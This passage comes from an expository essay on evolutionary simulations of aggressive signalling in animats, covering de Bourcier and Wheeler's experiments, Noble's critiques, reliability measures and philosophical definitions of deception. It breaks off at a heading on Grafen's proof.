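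The later of the two accounts draws a more cautious conclusion, which fits the evidence better. In December 1994, de Bourcier and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms enforcing relative honesty in their simulation were those Zahavi had described. By 1995, de Bourcier and Wheeler claimed only that the general logic of the handicap principle could carry over to groups of animals that all signal to one another. They also added the two findings that most limit this claim: moderate bluffing survived a high penalty on signalling, and a much higher penalty killed every agent.

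### One trait free to evolve

Noble objected more broadly to this line of work because the designers had built in most of the animats' complexity, including how they reacted to what they saw, and had left only exaggeration free to evolve. Noble also criticised the motivational system for imposing periodic aggression. That criticism seems to fit the earliest version better than the 1995 one, where an animat's aggression rises only when it advances on another.

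The objection matters because built-in details that look like technicalities can decide a simulation's outcome. Noble's example was a well-known model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which players on a grid cooperated with or cheated their neighbours and formed striking patterns. When Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance let the players update at different moments instead of all at once, the results changed completely. Nowak and May later replied to this criticism. In the animats' world, the built-in details include the strength of the retreat response, the rule that every animat must signal when it sees a rival, and the many values set by trial and error.

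De Bourcier and Wheeler thought the need to forage, chance in movement and constantly changing aggression were crucial to getting worthwhile results, though they admitted that these features also made the results harder to explain. Because the receiver's response is fixed, any change in bluffing between the low and high signalling costs must come from the cost and its effects on the population, not from receivers becoming more sceptical.

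De Bourcier and Wheeler showed that if rivals always retreat in proportion to the size of a threat, threats that take little to produce become greatly exaggerated, and those that take more are exaggerated less. Noble argued that a simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but that testing those assumptions requires evidence from the world.

Noble's own contest simulation left much more to evolution. Small neural networks controlled his animats, which met in pairs and could watch each other move towards attack or retreat. A strong animat could have evolved to advertise its willingness to fight with a costly advance, and a weaker one could have evolved to heed it. This should have led to fewer fights than in a control version where the animats could not see each other's movements. Noble found no significant difference, and concluded that Wheeler and de Bourcier's result did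 not extend to his model. The two simulations differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to any single difference, but Noble's receivers were free to ignore threats and seem to have done so.

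## What evolves when receivers can change how much they heed

In the second experiment that de Bourcier and Wheeler published in 1995, receivers had some freedom to ignore threats. Each animat inherited a receiving constant, K, as well as a signalling constant, and the threat that entered its movement rule became

T = R·(K/100)

where T is the threat the animat perceives, R is the signal that reaches it and K is a number from 0 to 200. An animat with a K of 0 ignores threats altogether. One with a K of 100 takes them at face value, as every animat did in the first experiment, and one with a K of 200 reacts as if each threat were twice as large.

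De Bourcier and Wheeler also let senders understate their aggression, so that the range of signalling strategies matched the range of receiving strategies. The new signalling rule was

S = A·(C/100)

with C now running from 0 to 200. On this scale a C of 100 gives an accurate signal, a C of 200 gives a signal of twice the sender's actual aggression, and a C of 0 amounts to sending no signal. An animat that was completely honest in the first experiment, with a C of 0 on the old scale, would have a C of 100 here.

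The rest of the world stayed the same. Each animat now had 16 bits of genes instead of eight, with the same chance of mutation per bit, so more than half of all offspring carried at least one mutation.

### Multiplying C by K

The signal that one animat sends is the signal that its neighbour receives, so R equals S. Putting the signalling rule into the receiving rule gives

T = A·(C/100)·(K/100) = A·C·K/10,000

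where A and C belong to the sender and K belongs to the receiver. The receiver perceives the sender's actual aggression whenever C times K comes to 10,000. An honest sender and a receiver that takes signals at face value meet this condition (100 × 100), but so do a sender that signals half its aggression and a receiver that doubles every signal (50 × 200). De Bourcier and Wheeler drew attention to this equivalence. The receiver behaves in the same way in both cases, but the sender that understates its aggression uses half as much energy on signalling.

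The table below applies the formula to the encounter from earlier sections. Both animats have an aggression level of 100, the receiver smells no food, and the sender fills half of one of the receiver's fields of view. The energy figures are for the high rate of 0.2 energy units per unit signalled, and at the low rate they are a hundred times smaller.

| Sender's C | Receiver's K | Signal | Perceived threat | Sender's energy per time step | Receiver moves directly towards sender | Receiver moves directly away |
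|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 40 | 59.3% | 1.2% |
| 175 | 175 | 175 | 306 | 35 | 21.3% | 64.5% |
| 125 | 125 | 125 | 156 | 25 | 31.1% | 48.2% |
| 25 | 175 | 25 | 44 | 5 | 47.3% | 21.2% |

Evolution could now change the effect of a threat much more than in the first experiment. The perceived threat could range from zero to 4A, depending on both animats, rather than from A to 2A.

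### Bluffs that receivers magnified

De Bourcier and Wheeler sorted the animats into four bands by C and, separately, into four bands by K: 0–50, 50–100, 100–150 and 150–200. They again plotted each band's total energy, but over 64,000 time steps because trends took longer to show.

When signals used little energy, animats with a C of 150–200 dominated for most of the run, as in other runs with the same signalling energy. This was expected, since exaggerating took almost no extra energy. The band with a K of 150–200 was also the strongest for most of the run, so receivers magnified threats that senders had already exaggerated. At the midpoints of these two bands, a receiver perceives a threat about three times the sender's actual aggression. This result was surprising because, by Maynard Smith's argument, animats that ignored such exaggerated threats should have prospered, and the signals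 should have lost their effect.

De Bourcier and Wheeler explained this by noting that an animat could judge a rival only by its threats, with no more reliable cue, such as body size, to fall back on. The less weight it gave to threats, the more its own aggression determined how it behaved towards its neighbours, and the more likely it was to blunder into a fight. In the encounter above, an animat that ignores threats has a 59% chance of moving directly towards its neighbour. With a K of 175 and a neighbour whose C is 175, the chance falls to 21%. Because fighting uses so much energy, a receiver that is too easily frightened may still be better off.

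This seems right, but it doesn't separate two reasons for a high K. Threats carry information about an animat's rivals, but a high K also makes the animat more cautious towards everyone, because a threat can only increase the weight it gives to retreating. The animats could not inherit a calmer temperament, since their aggression depended on their recent moves, or a general tendency to keep their distance. Raising K was the only inherited change that made an animat back away more readily from a given signal. K might therefore have risen because caution was beneficial, even if the threats had carried no information.

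A control run could have separated the two reasons. If the program had replaced each incoming signal with a random number of similar size and K had still risen, caution would have been enough to explain the rise. De Bourcier and Wheeler reported no such control.

The threats remained informative, however, because an animat's bluff was always a multiple of its actual aggression, whereas the bluffers in Maynard Smith's argument all make the same threat. If every animat had a C of 175, a receiver with a K of about 57 would perceive each sender's aggression exactly. Differences in C make perception less accurate, but within the 150–200 band one animat's signal can exceed that of an equally aggressive neighbour by at most a third.

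Bluffing therefore couldn't destroy the information in the signals, so receivers had no obvious reason to stop heeding them. But an accurate estimate would have required scaling the threats down. The receivers scaled them up, which fits a need for caution better than a need for information.

### A weaker combination

The heavy bluffers and highly attentive receivers did not always dominate. In low-price runs, animats with a C of 100–150 and those with a K of 100–150 often became more common at the same time. The clearest case in the plotted run came after about step 46,000, when receivers in the 100–150 band temporarily displaced those in the 150–200 band.

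De Bourcier and Wheeler based their explanation on watching the animats during such periods. An animat with a somewhat lower K perceives threats as smaller, so it advances on others more often. Each advance raises its aggression, which makes its signals larger. Neighbours with a very high K retreat from these signals, and the bolder animat takes their feeding space. Its advantage disappears once most of the population has the same lower K, because few easily frightened neighbours are left to displace. Mutants with a higher C and K can then spread again.

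The advantage of boldness here depends on how common it is, as in the game of escalation and display. This also supports the view that K partly controlled how cautious the agents were.

It is less clear why C should fall along with K. De Bourcier and Wheeler conjectured that because the bolder animats were more aggressive, a lower C was enough to give them signals as large as before, and that signalling at a lower level saved a little energy. But the saving is tiny when signals use this little energy. An animat with an aggression level of 140 and a C of 125 instead of 175 saves 0.14 units per time step, so it would need more than 300 steps to save the equivalent of one particle of food.

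The pairing may also have been a by-product of inheritance, since each offspring received both constants from its only parent. A lineage that spread because of its K would have carried its C along, whether or not that C was useful. This could easily explain a single episode, but it is a poorer explanation if the same pairing recurred in separate runs, and de Bourcier and Wheeler did describe such challenges as common.

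They called the two combinations attractors, meaning states the population tended to settle into, and judged the one with the highest C and K to be much stronger. Randomness in the animats' movements and the constant rise and fall of aggression occasionally pushed the population towards the weaker one.

### When senders understated their aggression

When the penalty for signalling was a hundred times higher, the band with a C of 0–50 was the strongest for most of the run, meaning that its animats signalled no more than half their actual aggression. The receivers hardly changed, and the band with a K of 150–200 dominated again.

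When signalling uses this much energy, a sender saves a great deal by understating its aggression. An animat with an aggression level of 100 and a C of 25 uses 5 units per time step on signalling, while an honest signal would use 20. If it always has a rival in view and finds no food, it can live for about 37 time steps on its starting energy, compared with 13 for an honest animat. The food supply could support about 90 such animats, or about 31 honest ones.

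De Bourcier and Wheeler reported that understatement did not make fights more frequent, even though an animat that perceives too little threat is more likely to advance into one. Receivers made up for the small signals by giving them great weight. In their view, the population tended towards a state that was equivalent to reliable signalling, judged by how receivers behaved. Receivers stayed out of fights as if they had accurate information, and senders saved energy. De Bourcier and Wheeler concluded that "something very like the handicap principle does operate", even though expensive signals had become less accurate.

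They called the example of a sender with a C of 50 and a receiver with a K of 200 over-simplified, because it involved one sender and one receiver, whereas animats signalled to several others at once and received signals in return. They also acknowledged that some "cheating" survived, since animats in the three bands with a higher C had some success. They thought this was because receivers reacted so strongly that senders sometimes gained more from a larger signal than they lost by making it.

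Mutation may explain more simply why those bands survived. If the program read the bits for C as an ordinary binary number, mutation would have moved about one in ten offspring of parents in the 0–50 band into a higher band, whether or not larger signals were useful.

### Did the receivers make up the difference?

The formula for perceived threat lets us check the claim. A receiver fully compensates for an understated signal when C·K = 10,000. Since K cannot exceed 200, full compensation is impossible if C is below 50. For example, if a sender has a C of 25, the threat a receiver perceives is at most half the sender's actual aggression.

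The dominant bands at the high price were a C of 0–50 and a K of 150–200. Only the most extreme pairing within them, a C of exactly 50 with a K of exactly 200, gives a threat equal to A. Every other pairing gives less. At the midpoints, 25 and 175, the perceived threat is

T = A·25·175/10,000 ≈ 0.44·A

so the receiver perceives less than half of the sender's aggression. In the encounter shown in the table, it would then be more than twice as likely to move directly towards its neighbour as directly away. With accurate signals, the two chances would be equal.

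The midpoints are only a guide. If most of the dominant senders had a C just under 50 and most of the receivers had a K near 200, compensation would have been almost complete. If the senders clustered near zero, there would have been almost no compensation. A plot of the average C and K over time would have shown how complete the compensation was, but de Bourcier and Wheeler plotted only the energy in each band.

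Their plots also don't show which values of C and K occurred together. If each dominant band held 60% of the population's energy, for example, the animats in both bands could have held anything from 20% to 60% of it. This overlap matters less for a single encounter, where C and K come from different animats, but it matters for any claim that evolution favoured a particular pair of strategies. It also matters for the description of two attractors at the low price, which assumes that the bands that rose together contained the same animats.

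The same K band dominated at both prices, which is a more serious problem for the idea of compensation. If K had evolved to correct for the senders' inaccuracy, it should have been low when senders exaggerated and high when they understated. A sender with a C of 175 calls for a K of about 57, and a sender with a C of 25 calls for a K of 400. Instead, receivers amplified threats whether they were far too large or far too small. This is expected if animats generally did better by being cautious, and it makes the rough match between senders and receivers at the high price look partly accidental.

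The low frequency of fights is weaker evidence than it first seems, because De Bourcier and Wheeler gave no counts and did not say which runs they were comparing. Fights may also have stayed rare for some other reason, such as a lower general level of aggression.

The dominant bands also lay at the limits of the permitted range in both runs. At the low price, C and K were both in the top band. At the high price, C was in the bottom band and K in the top. Selection might have taken K well beyond 200 if the program had allowed it, perhaps far enough to compensate for the understated signals, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have.

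The result also strengthens a doubt about the first experiment, where C could not fall below complete honesty, because C did fall below that level once it could. The receivers' high attentiveness in the second experiment is a weak explanation for the senders' quieter signals, since it makes threats more efficient. With a K of 175, a sender needs 43% less energy to produce a given amount of perceived threat than with a K of 100. If larger threats bring diminishing returns, the sender should therefore aim for more perceived threat.

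But at the midpoints it produced only 0.44·A. If conditions were otherwise similar, much of the apparent honesty in the first experiment probably came from the lower limit on C.

De Bourcier and Wheeler did not claim to fully understand these runs, and said further analysis was their next task. The bibliography page *Peter de Bourcier* lists a later conference paper, *The Truth is Out There* (1997), on the evolution of reliability in aggressive communication systems.

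### What K could not change

K set the strength of a receiver's response but not its direction, so receivers still could not test or attack a suspected bluffer. They could only ignore it and let it waste its energy.

Each animat also applied the same K to every sender. It had no memory of past encounters, so it could not give less weight to a neighbour that had just threatened and run away than to one that had just fought. Selection could lower K across the population if heeding threats proved harmful, but no individual bluffer could lose credibility for its own bluffs.

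The response was also strictly proportional, so an animat could not ignore small threats and retreat from large ones, or treat all threats above some level as equally serious. Because K stayed the same for life, an animat gave threats the same weight when it was well fed as when it was close to starving and a single time step of fighting might kill it.

Noble objected that only exaggeration could evolve. This is true of the earlier versions, but once K was added, it could evolve too. However, K was a single number, and the designers had still fixed almost everything else about how an animat reacted to its rivals.

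### Receivers with other options

In other simulations, receivers often don't heed bluffs even when signals are their only source of information. This counts against the explanation that animats heed bluffs because they have no other information.

In Noble's contest simulation, an animat could judge its opponent's strength only by how the opponent moved. Strong animats were generally more aggressive, so these movements gave some information about strength, but receivers made almost no use of it. By the fourth time step, an opponent's strength accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how far an animat had moved towards attack or retreat. The weakest animats opened with an aggressive move about a third of the time, and some of these bluffers won. But weak animats won at a similar rate in the control version, where their opponents couldn't see them move, so we can explain these wins without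 assuming that opponents heeded the bluffs.

Noble's weak animats could also avoid fights without heeding their opponents, by retreating because they knew they were weak. Even in the control version, the animats avoided all-out fights most of the time. In De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats, K was the only inherited trait that could increase caution. This difference may explain why receivers evolved to heed threats in De Bourcier and Wheeler's world and to ignore them in Noble's.

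Kyle Wagner's simulation of food calls, published in 2000, is another exception. *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language*, by Wagner, Reggia and colleagues, describes its agents, which could eat only when at least one other agent was in the same cell of a grid. They could see only their own cell but could receive signals from several cells away, so signals were their only information about distant food. When signalling carried no penalty, agents signalled constantly to attract company. Their signals were then a poor guide to where food was, and receivers tended to ignore them. An animat's threat never became uninformative in this way, because the size of the threat still depended on the sender's aggression.

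Wagner and colleagues also summarise de Bourcier and Wheeler's findings, saying that reliable signals evolved only when they were costly, or when they were partially reliable and the only means of learning about an opponent. This summary oversimplifies the results. Low-cost signals evolved into heavy bluffs, and de Bourcier and Wheeler used the lack of other information to explain why receivers heeded the bluffs, not how signals became reliable. The costly signals were understated, and whether they count as reliable depends on the doubtful claim about compensation.

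A game designed by Seth Bullock resembles the second experiment more closely, because the sender's rule and the receiver's rule both evolve and both are linear. Noble, Di Paolo and Bullock, in *Adaptive Factors in the Evolution of Signalling Systems*, explain how it works. A sender has a hidden quality, q, and produces an advertisement of size a. The receiver sees only the advertisement and makes a response of size p. The two then score as follows:

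- the receiver gets 1/(1 + |p − q|), which is highest when its response exactly matches the sender's quality;
- the sender gets p·q^R − a·q^S, so it always benefits from a larger response.

The exponent R determines how the value of a response changes with the sender's quality, and S does the same for the cost of advertising. Bullock let separate populations of senders and receivers evolve for 1,000 generations. Some runs began with complete honesty, some with random strategies, and some with silent senders and unresponsive receivers. Signalling survived only when R was greater than S. Otherwise it disappeared, even in runs that began with complete honesty.

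Bullock's receivers gained only from accuracy, so they had no reason to keep responding to advertisements that carried no information about quality. An animat's success depended on how much it ate and how often it fought, and it could do well by overestimating every rival. Its response could therefore persist largely regardless of whether the signal was true. Similarly, receivers in one of Noble's other simulations kept responding because the same sensitivity helped them find food.

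De Bourcier and Wheeler's explanation could be tested more directly by giving the animats a second, reliable source of information about their rivals and a separate inherited weight for that information. Wheeler and de Bourcier had already built animats that could perceive one another's strength accurately. If K fell once such a cue was available, that would support the view that receivers had heeded bluffs because they had no better information. Testing whether caution was the real reason would also require giving the animats an inherited tendency to keep away from others that did not depend on threats.

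## What a signal means and how dishonesty is measured

If a sender signals half its aggression and the receiver doubles every signal, the effect is the same as if the sender signalled accurately and the receiver took signals at face value. Whether the understating sender is dishonest depends on what its signal means, because a threat can be false only if it has to match something to be true.

Researchers have settled the meaning of signals in at least four ways:

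- by the designer's scale, which compares the signal with the quantity that the programmer meant it to represent;
- by the statistical link between the signal and the sender's state, whatever the programmer intended;
- by the response that the signal produces;
- by the history of selection on both the signal and the response.

De Bourcier and Wheeler used the designer's scale. They called the least exaggerating animats the most reliable, because these animats' signals came closest to their actual disposition to move aggressively. This suited the first experiment, where receivers took every signal at face value. But the scale only made sense because of the movement rule they had written for the receivers. If that rule had halved every signal, an animat that doubled its threats would have had exactly the same effect as an honest one had under the actual rule.

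Outside a simulation, no programmer sets the scale that relates a signal to what it represents. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine an alarm call that is 110 − N decibels loud when a predator is N metres away. A species that called 10 decibels louder at every distance would not be exaggerating if its receivers had evolved to expect the louder calls.

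Judging a signal by the response to it requires no scale, but it makes a sender's honesty depend on its audience. If an animat signals accurately and its neighbours start treating every threat as twice as strong, the animat effectively becomes a bluffer even though its own signalling has not changed.

### Uniform and varied exaggeration

Suppose a weak sender has an aggression level of 50 and a strong one has a level of 100. If both double their signals, they emit 100 and 200. A receiver that halves every signal recovers the true levels. If only the weak sender doubles its signal, both emit 100, and no receiver can tell them apart.

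On the designer's scale, the senders are less honest when both double their signals, overstating their aggression by 150 units in total, than when only the weak sender exaggerates, by 50 units. But receivers can still work out each sender's aggression when both double, whereas they learn nothing from the signals when only the weak sender exaggerates. Uniform exaggeration misleads only receivers that cannot adjust for it, but when exaggeration varies between senders, all receivers lose information.

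The loss is complete in this example because the weak sender exaggerates just enough to match the strong one. If the weak sender tripled its signal while the strong sender doubled its own, they would emit 150 and 200. A receiver could still tell them apart, but it would have to divide the first signal by three and the second by two to recover the true levels. De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats could not do this because each applied a single receiving constant to every signal.

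Signals can also lose only part of their information. Suppose that weak and strong senders are equally common and that half of the weak ones double their signals. A signal of 50 then always comes from a weak sender, while a signal of 100 comes from a strong sender two times in three. A receiver that sees 100 learns that its rival is more likely to be strong than weak, but it will be wrong a third of the time if it assumes its rival is strong.

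### A measure of reliability

In *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) developed a way to measure such losses. The robots searched for food in groups and could emit blue light, so Mitri asked how well the light showed a robot where the food was.

Mitri divided each robot's view into four quadrants. At every time step when the robot could see blue light, Mitri ranked the quadrants from the most light to the least and noted which one contained the food. Write p₁ for the proportion of these steps when the food lay in the brightest quadrant, p₂ for the second brightest, and so on. The remaining uncertainty about the food's direction is the Shannon entropy of these proportions,

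H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

and the reliability of the signal is

R = (H_max − H)/H_max

where H_max is the entropy when the food is equally likely to lie in any quadrant, about 1.39. R is 0 when the light gives no guide to the food and 1 when it gives a perfect one. If the food lay in the brightest quadrant 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, H would be about 0.94 and R about 0.32.

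Mitri also calculated an information score, using the reliability formula but including the time steps when a robot could see no light. In one set of experiments, reliability averaged 0.36 and information only 0.16. The lights were a fairly good guide when robots could see them, but often no light was visible. Comparing the two scores helps to distinguish misleading senders from those that emit no light.

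R also reaches 1 if the food always lies in the *darkest* quadrant. A robot could then find the food by heading away from the light. Like uniform exaggeration, a consistent reversal misleads only receivers that respond to it wrongly.

The same idea applies to threats if R is the share of a receiver's uncertainty that the signal removes. When both kinds of sender double their signals, R is 1. When all the weak senders double and the strong ones do not, R is 0. When half of the weak senders double, a signal of 50 occurs in a quarter of encounters and leaves no uncertainty. A signal of 100 occurs in the other three-quarters and leaves 92% of the original uncertainty. On average 69% remains, so R is about 0.31.

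R measures what a receiver could learn, which may be very different from how the receiver acts. De Bourcier and Wheeler's first animats would have retreated too readily from a population of uniform doublers, even though R would have been 1. R also doesn't show which individual signals were false or who gained from them.

### Deception as misinformation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the statistical link between signals and states to define deception. He worked with sender-receiver games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The state and the act determine what each player gets.

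Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote the definition of deception from Skyrms's 2010 book. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense.

When half of the weak senders double, a weak sender's threat of 100 fits this definition. The threat raises the probability that the sender is strong from 1/2 to 2/3, even though this sender is weak. If the receiver retreats, the sender gains food that the receiver could have had. The definition doesn't require beliefs or intentions, so it can apply to an animat or a bacterium.

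Fallis and Lewis broadly agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they object to Skyrms's test for what is misleading. If a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and you lift an empty one, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so a false possibility has become more probable. By Skyrms's test you have received misinformation, even though you have learnt something about where the ball is.

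This matters for one of Skyrms's own examples of deception, a game with three equally likely states. The sender uses one signal for two of the states, and the receiver responds with a compromise act that gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8. If the receiver knew which of the two states was the true one, it would choose an act that gave it 10 and the sender 2. The signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2, just as lifting an empty cup does.

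In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) describe this as withholding information rather than deceiving. The receiver always chooses an act that works reasonably well in both states, and its average payoff rises from 6.7 without signals to 8.7 with them. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez similarly objects that Skyrms's theory counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

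The objection seems right. Fallis and Lewis would count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. When there are only two possible states, as in the example of weak and strong senders, their test agrees with Skyrms's, because the probability of the false state can rise only if the probability of the true state falls.

They also object to his test for whether the sender benefits, which compares the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal gives the sender a payoff of 4 instead of 0, so it passes the test. But another signal, which misleads no one, would give the sender 12. Selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer, and its presence might be an accident.

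Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. Under Fallis and Lewis's earlier account, the predator's flash is not deceptive once males have evolved to treat a flash as a sign of either a mate or a predator, in proportion to how often they meet each, because every flash then carries true information. They accepted this result, though they agreed that the flash seemed deceptive. *Animal deception and the content of signals*, their later paper, offers a different account of content, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

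A signal's statistical link to the world already includes its false uses. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that Skyrms's account therefore leaves no room for misrepresentation. Skyrms later accepted that meaning and information had to be distinguished. Skyrms and Barrett (2019) discuss drongos in *Propositional content in signals*. These birds give alarm calls when no predator is near and steal the food that other animals abandon. If the call means "there is a predator, or I want your food", it can never be false.

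Skyrms and Barrett propose that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. An alarm call means "predator" because both benefit when the receiver flees a real predator. We can extend this to threats. If a strong sender really will fight, both animals may be better off if the rival leaves, so the threat means "I will fight". A weak sender that makes the same threat sends a false signal, no matter how common such bluffs become.

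### Meaning from the history of selection

Noble had run into the same difficulty in 1998. Vervet monkeys have a bark that warns of leopards. If the bark means whatever triggers it, then a monkey that also barks at a hyena has made no mistake, because the bark means "leopard or hyena".

Noble's solution came from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A trait's proper function is whatever it did for earlier generations that caused selection to favour it. Barks at leopards helped vervets survive because other vervets fled from a real danger, so the bark means "leopard" even if many barks are false alarms. Because the bark keeps this meaning, it is false when no leopard is present.

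Noble then classified the ways in which one animal can influence another by asking whether the act and the response are each doing what selection favoured them for:

| | The response is fulfilling its proper function | The response is not fulfilling its proper function |
|---|---|---|
| **Influencing the receiver is the proper function of the act** | Proper signalling: a honeybee's dance directs other bees to food | Manipulation: an angler fish's lure attracts a small fish that is hunting for worms |
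| **Influencing the receiver is not the proper function of the act** | Exploitation: a cheetah picks out an antelope that moves as if injured | Accidental influence: a mole flees from the vibrations of a pig digging for truffles |

The classification can separate cases that look identical. A bird with a broken wing flies erratically, and a fox that chases it exploits information the bird did not evolve to give. If a healthy bird flies the same way to draw the fox away from the nest, the bird manipulates the fox's habit of chasing easy prey.

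Noble reserved the word "communication" for proper signalling. In 1984 the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins defined signals more broadly, as any act or structure that benefits an animal by changing how others behave, which would include the angler fish's lure. Noble's narrower definition still does not require proper signals to be true. Beavers, for example, slap their tails to warn of danger, but they are nervous enough to do it often when there is none.

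In de Bourcier and Wheeler's first experiment, selection favoured exaggerated signals because they drove rivals away. The receivers' retreat was built in and selection never acted on it, so it has no proper function in Millikan's sense, and the bluffs come closest to manipulation in Noble's scheme.

The second experiment, where heeding could evolve, is harder to classify because the answer depends on why heeding spread. If selection favoured heeding because threats showed how aggressive a rival was, the result was proper signalling. If heeding spread only because caution was beneficial, receivers were not evolving to get information from the signal, and the bluffs were again closer to manipulation. A record of how animats behaved at the end of a run doesn't show which of these happened. Noble acknowledged that proper functions can be hard to establish in practice.

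### Meaning from what keeps a signal in use

A signal may also now survive for a different reason from the one that first made it spread. Shea and colleagues therefore look at what keeps a signalling system stable. They define the functional content of a signal as follows:

1. Find the baseline, which is what each player would get on average if the receiver ignored signals and always chose the single best act.
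2. Take each state in which senders use the signal, and check whether the receiver's response gives *both* players more than their baseline.
3. Weight each state that passes by its probability given the signal and by the smaller of the two players' gains. If the receiver varies its response, average the gains over its possible acts.
4. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

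If the receiver always responds to signal M with act A, the weight of a state S that passes is

x(S) = P(S | M) × min[v_r(A, S) − b_r, v_s(A, S) − b_s]

where v_r and v_s are the payoffs to receiver and sender, and b_r and b_s are their baselines. A signal has functional content only if selection is holding the system at an equilibrium and the receiver does not respond to every signal in the same way.

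Shea and colleagues apply this to a courtship game. A quarter of males are of high quality and always send a costly signal. A third of the low-quality males send it too. Females accept half of the males that send it and reject all other males. A male that sends the signal is equally likely to be of high or low quality, so the signal rules out neither. But females gain from accepting a male only when he is of high quality. The functional content of the signal is therefore that the male is of high quality, which is false when a low-quality male sends it. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she does not.

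The account gives a reasonable result in this game, but its formula has problems with threats. Suppose weak and strong rivals are equally common, and weak ones run if challenged while strong ones fight. With the figures from the game of escalation and display, a receiver gains 40 by challenging a weak rival, loses 30 on average by challenging a strong one, and gets 0 by retreating. Without signals, its best policy is to challenge everyone, for an average gain of 5.

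If a strong rival makes a true threat and the receiver retreats, the receiver gets 0, which is 30 better than fighting but still below its baseline of 5. The threat therefore has no functional content, even though heeding it was worthwhile. This happens because the baseline is an average over all rivals, and a receiver that meets a strong one ends up below it whether it fights or retreats.

We could fix this by comparing the receiver's payoff with what it would have got by challenging *the same* rival. The threat then means that the sender is strong. Shea and colleagues suggest that baselines may need to be more local when signals are costly. They also acknowledge that in some games with costly signals, both players do worse at equilibrium than they would without signalling, so the signals have no functional content.

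### One doubled threat

Suppose that a weak sender with an aggression level of 50 emits a signal of 100, and its rival takes the signal at face value and retreats. The accounts differ on whether this is dishonest, and some verdicts depend on what other senders do:

| Account | Every sender doubles | Half of the weak senders double, and no strong ones | All of the weak senders double, and no strong ones |
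|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's scale | Overstated by 50 | Overstated by 50 | Overstated by 50 |
| Response produced | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Reliability of the signals, adapted from Mitri | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Skyrms's 2010 definition | Not deceptive, because 100 identifies a weak sender | Deceptive | Not deceptive, because 100 carries no information |
| Noble, if the retreat is built in | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
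| Shea and colleagues, with the repaired baseline | No content, because retreating is not an equilibrium response | False, if the mixture is stable | No content, because every sender emits the same signal |

The accounts agree most closely when only some of the weak senders bluff. A threat is then still some evidence of strength, and the bluffers benefit from that.

Skyrms's definition gives its strangest result when every weak sender bluffs. The signal then carries no information, so no bluff can shift the probabilities in the wrong direction. Yet a receiver built to retreat still loses 40 each time it meets a weak rival. Skyrms's probabilities describe what a receiver adjusted to the senders' behaviour could infer, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a receiver that cannot adjust. The response a threat produces is the better test of dishonesty in de Bourcier and Wheeler's first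 experiment.

Whether a signal counts as deceptive can also depend on whether we judge one encounter or the average. Mitri calls a signal deceptive if it leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it, and classes bluffs about strength as merely unreliable. When half of the weak senders bluff, a receiver that heeds threats gets 40 less in each encounter with a bluffer than if it had challenged it. But it averages 10 over all encounters, because it avoids fights with strong rivals and challenges the weak ones that signal honestly. If it ignored threats and challenged everyone, it would average 5.

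Receivers do better by heeding threats until three-quarters of the weak senders bluff. But a weak sender gains 40 from a successful bluff and nothing from an honest signal. Unless bluffing carries a penalty, bluffers will spread past that proportion, as in Maynard Smith's argument against penalty-free threats.

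## When the cost of making a signal keeps it honest

Weak animals bluff when a threat can win them food and they lose nothing if it fails. The cost of making the signal can stop them if it is too high for a weak sender but low enough for a strong one. How high it has to be depends on how much the sender gains from the receiver's response. Calculating this requires a game in which both senders and receivers can change what they do.

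Suppose a sender is either strong or weak, and only the sender knows which. It can threaten or stay silent. Its rival sees only whether it threatens, and then retreats or stands its ground. The rival does better by retreating from strong senders and standing its ground against weak ones, but both kinds of sender want it to retreat. Let V_S and V_W be the value of a retreat to a strong and a weak sender, and C_S and C_W be what each loses by threatening.

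Imagine a population in which only strong senders threaten, and rivals retreat only from threats. A strong sender gets V_S − C_S by threatening and 0 by staying silent. A weak sender gets 0 by staying silent and would get V_W − C_W by bluffing. Neither can gain by switching if

V_S > C_S and V_W < C_W

Honest threats are an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if the rival's response is worth more than the signal costs for a strong sender, but less than it costs for a weak one. Strong senders then always threaten and weak senders never do, so rivals can't gain by changing how they respond either.

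| Worth of retreat (strong, weak) | Cost of threat (strong, weak) | Net gain from threatening (strong, weak) | Who threatens, if rivals retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 4, 12 | 6, −2 | Strong senders only |
| 10, 10 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | Both |
| 10, 3 | 4, 4 | 6, −1 | Strong senders only |

If a threat costs a strong sender 4 and a weak sender 12, it is harder on the weak one, as Zahavi supposed. A weak sender would then lose 2 by bluffing, because the rival's retreat is worth only 10 to it. If the threat costs both senders 4 and the retreat is worth 10 to both, everyone threatens. The rival then learns nothing from a threat, so its response depends on how common strong senders are. It keeps retreating if they are common, but if they are rare it stops, and threats disappear as they do in Maynard Smith's argument.

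When a rival's retreat is worth 10 to the strong sender and only 3 to the weak one, threats are honest even though they cost both senders the same. The values might differ this way if a strong animal could hold the feeding ground its rival had left, while a weak one would soon lose it to another animal.

### Grafen's proof

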